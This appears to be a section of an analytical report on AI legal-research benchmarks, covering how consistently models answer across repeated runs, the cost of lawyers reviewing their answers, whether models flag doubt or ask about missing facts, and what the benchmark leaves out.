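Some models fail the same questions repeatedly, while others fail unpredictably. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was 97.8%. If its errors were spread evenly across questions, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time and half from questions it failed only sometimes.

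The benchmark includes only questions that at least one model had failed, so these figures don't estimate reliability in everyday use. Most of the errors also came from reading images. But even on text-only questions, the nine best models got only 83% to 97% of groups right every time.

We don't know which pattern legal research follows. A model with a 55% score might always answer the same 55% of questions correctly, so its pass^4 would also be 55%. Or it might have a 55% chance on every question, so its pass^4 would be 9% and its pass@4 would be 96%. In the second case, a vendor that reported the best of four attempts could advertise 96% for a tool that gives users a complete answer about half the time.

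Tests of other professional work suggest that the truth lies between these extremes:

- Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, ran 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law eight times each. Gemini 3 Flash completed 24.0% on a single run, 36.7% at least once and 13.4% every time.
- *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi K3 completed 93.9% at least once but only 17.6% every time. GPT-6 Astra was fifth on single runs and second on completing a task all 20 times.
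- *CoworkerBench* (2026) ran 100 office tasks three times each. Depending on the model and its settings, between 19% and 47% of tasks had mixed results.

Models have improved since the first of these came out in January. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* reports that GPT-6 Astra now completes 73.4% of the corporate law tasks on a single run. That figure doesn't measure how many of the tasks the model would complete on every run.

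Older evidence shows that a model's answers to the same legal question can vary when the law is open to argument. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) based 500 questions on federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, and asked three models each question 20 times at a setting that should minimise randomness. Across the 20 runs, Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

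A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers and found neither analysis unsound. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. So a change in which party won wasn't necessarily an error, but a lawyer who asked only once could easily have mistaken a close question for a settled one.

A model's output can also vary between runs on routine tasks. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model extract the legal issues and references from 50 judgments twice, with identical settings. On issues that both runs identified, the two runs' references matched with an F1 score of 73.2%, compared with 97.1% for two human experts. An evaluator who compared a single run with an expert's work might therefore mistake random variation for a consistent weakness.

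Because a model's answers can vary between sessions, lawyers can catch some errors by asking a question twice in separate sessions. If the question has a settled answer and the two conclusions conflict, at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because models often repeat their mistakes.

### What a perfect score would prove

Even a perfect score on Legal Research Bench would not rule out rare failures. If a model's true failure rate is f, its chance of passing all 208 questions is (1 − f)²⁰⁸. This is 5% when f is about 1.4%, so a perfect score would let us rule out higher failure rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a 1.4% failure rate, a firm that asked 1,000 such questions a year would get about 14 defective answers.

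To show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%, we would need it to pass about 3,000 questions without a failure. Writing that many would take 12,000 hours, at four attorney-hours per question. Running the existing 208 questions 15 times each would take much less work, but we would learn little about how the model handles new questions.

### From a score to a decision

If a lawyer gets 100 answers from a model with a 55% all-pass score, about 45 will lack something required or cite a bad source, and nothing will mark which ones. Claude Opus 4.8's incomplete answer to the trailer question, for example, has numbered sections and the heading "No applicable escape hatch on these facts". Drozdov and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, because these answers can look authoritative even when the main conclusion is wrong.

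The lawyer therefore has to review all 100 answers. The figures for the three levels of review below are invented but plausible. Each defect found takes two hours to fix, and researching a question from scratch takes four.

| Review | Hours per answer | Share of defects found | Defects left | Total hours, with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick read | 0.5 | 40% | 27 | 86 |
| Check of sources and reasoning | 1.5 | 80% | 9 | 222 |
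| Nearly a second research job | 3 | 95% | about 2 | 386 |
| No AI | – | – | ? | 400 |

The most thorough review saves only 14 hours. If that review took more than about 3 hours and 9 minutes per answer, checking would take more time than the model saved. A review that finds 95% of the defects may well take that long, because the lawyer has to search for missing authorities.

The right level of review depends on how much harm each remaining defect does. If a defect eventually does harm equivalent to 10 hours' work, the middle option has the lowest total, at 312 hours. If the harm is equivalent to 50 hours, the middle option totals 672 hours and the thorough one about 498. Many defects will do no harm, since the missing point may not affect the advice, but one that loses a case could do harm equivalent to far more than 50 hours.

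The table has a question mark for lawyers working alone because the leaderboard lists only models, so we don't know how often lawyers would meet every criterion on these questions. If they would leave defects in 5 of 100 answers, and each of those answers adds 50 hours, the total without AI is 650 hours and the thorough review is clearly better. If they would leave defects in only one, the total is 450 hours and working alone is better.

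A higher score helps less than we might expect. With an 80% model and the middle level of review, the total falls from 222 hours to 182, and the remaining defects fall from 9 to 4. Most of that time is spent checking answers that were already right. A 55% model that reliably flagged its own bad answers would save more. The lawyer could research the 45 flagged questions from scratch in 180 hours and use the other 55 answers as they are, with no defects left from the model.

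### Do models flag doubt or missing facts?

No current model comes close to that. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models gave the great majority of their wrong answers without any sign of doubt. A model judge found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. A second judge gave lower figures but the same order. Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct answers for doubt, so we can't tell whether the models expressed doubt more often when they were wrong, as they would need to for it to be a useful warning.

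A legal answer can also go wrong because the client left out a fact. On November 12, 2026, Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released SG-LegalClarify, which tests for this. For example, someone who asks about the penalty for speeding in Singapore has to say what they were driving, how fast they were going and how many demerit points they already have (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*).

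Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions about Singapore law, 760 of which lack facts needed to answer them. Each of the 760 also has a complete version, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. The 19 models could ask a simulated user questions before answering.

Without web search, models asked no questions in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts. Across those scenarios, they asked for an average of only 39% of the relevant missing facts. They also asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the scenarios where no facts were missing.

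These rates imply that models asked no questions in about 1,088 scenarios, and 296 of those (27%) lacked a necessary fact. The absence of questions therefore did not reliably mean that a scenario was complete. The share would differ for real clients, who may leave out facts more or less often than the test does.

A model that asks about every missing fact can still give bad advice. In trials with web search where a model did ask about every missing fact, it reached the right conclusion 55.6% of the time, a wrong one 32.1% of the time, and no conclusion 12.3% of the time. Knowing which facts matter and applying the law to them seem to be partly separate skills.

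Scoring rules can discourage models from admitting doubt. Under all-pass grading, a model that admits it couldn't settle a required point gets the same zero as one that is confidently wrong, so guessing can only help its score. A benchmark could instead give one point for a correct answer, none for declining to answer, and a penalty of c points for a wrong answer. A model would then gain from answering only if its chance of being right was above c / (1 + c), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty. With a one-point penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon's 116 correct and 92 incorrect answers would give it a net score of 24 out of 208, or about 12%.

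A benchmark can also give too much credit for caution. Mercor (2026) revised APEX-Agents in September so that it no longer rewards noncommittal answers. A lawyer who asks whether a client can stop paying rent needs an answer when the law provides one. Evaluators therefore have to check whether a model's doubt is justified, for example by mixing questions with missing facts and complete ones, as SG-LegalClarify does.

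### What the test leaves out

Legal Research Bench covers only U.S. law in English, so its scores may not predict how well models research the law of other countries. Even with web search, the models in SG-LegalClarify met only 56.5% of the criteria for stating the correct legal rule under Singapore law. *CrossLex* (2026) tests models on the law of China, California and Germany and finds that they have persistent difficulty reasoning across jurisdictions. It includes only questions on which several models agreed about the answer and its citations, which probably makes the test easier.

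Contested questions, such as the split appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, are missing too. The models they tested matched the court's decision 46% to 54% of the time, which is about chance. But some of the judges also disagreed with the decision, so matching the court isn't a good measure of legal skill on such questions.

An attorney has selected and written down the facts in advance, and the agent has no tool for asking the client about anything else. A lawyer handling the trailer question would probably ask who keeps the trailers when the lease ends. Drozdov and colleagues say future tests should measure whether agents ask for clarification, admit uncertainty and defer to a person.

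The test also leaves out strategy, negotiation, client counselling and most drafting, and a strong research score doesn't guarantee good results on them. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 4.8 on Legal Research Bench, 48.08% to 43.75%, but on Harvey's file-based legal tasks Mercor lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 2.7% and Opus 4.8 at 9.4%. Longer rubrics can explain why both models scored so low on Harvey's tasks, but they don't readily explain why the order changed.

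Some newer datasets cover parts of this gap. *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) includes questions that require a model to argue for one side under Canadian federal law, and others that leave out necessary information. However, language models audited the quality of the examples, a weaker check than review by lawyers.

Finally, the agents search the open web and CourtListener, without the paid databases and citators that many lawyers use. Harvey's *introducing big law bench research* lists access to non-public data as one way to improve AI research, and better sources would probably raise scores on Legal Research Bench too. But the lack of a citator doesn't seem to be the main problem, because the original thirteen models scored 28.7% on questions about whether a rule is still good law or how it has changed, slightly above their overall average. Running the same models on the same questions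 with a paid database would show how many of the failures come from the sources rather than the models.
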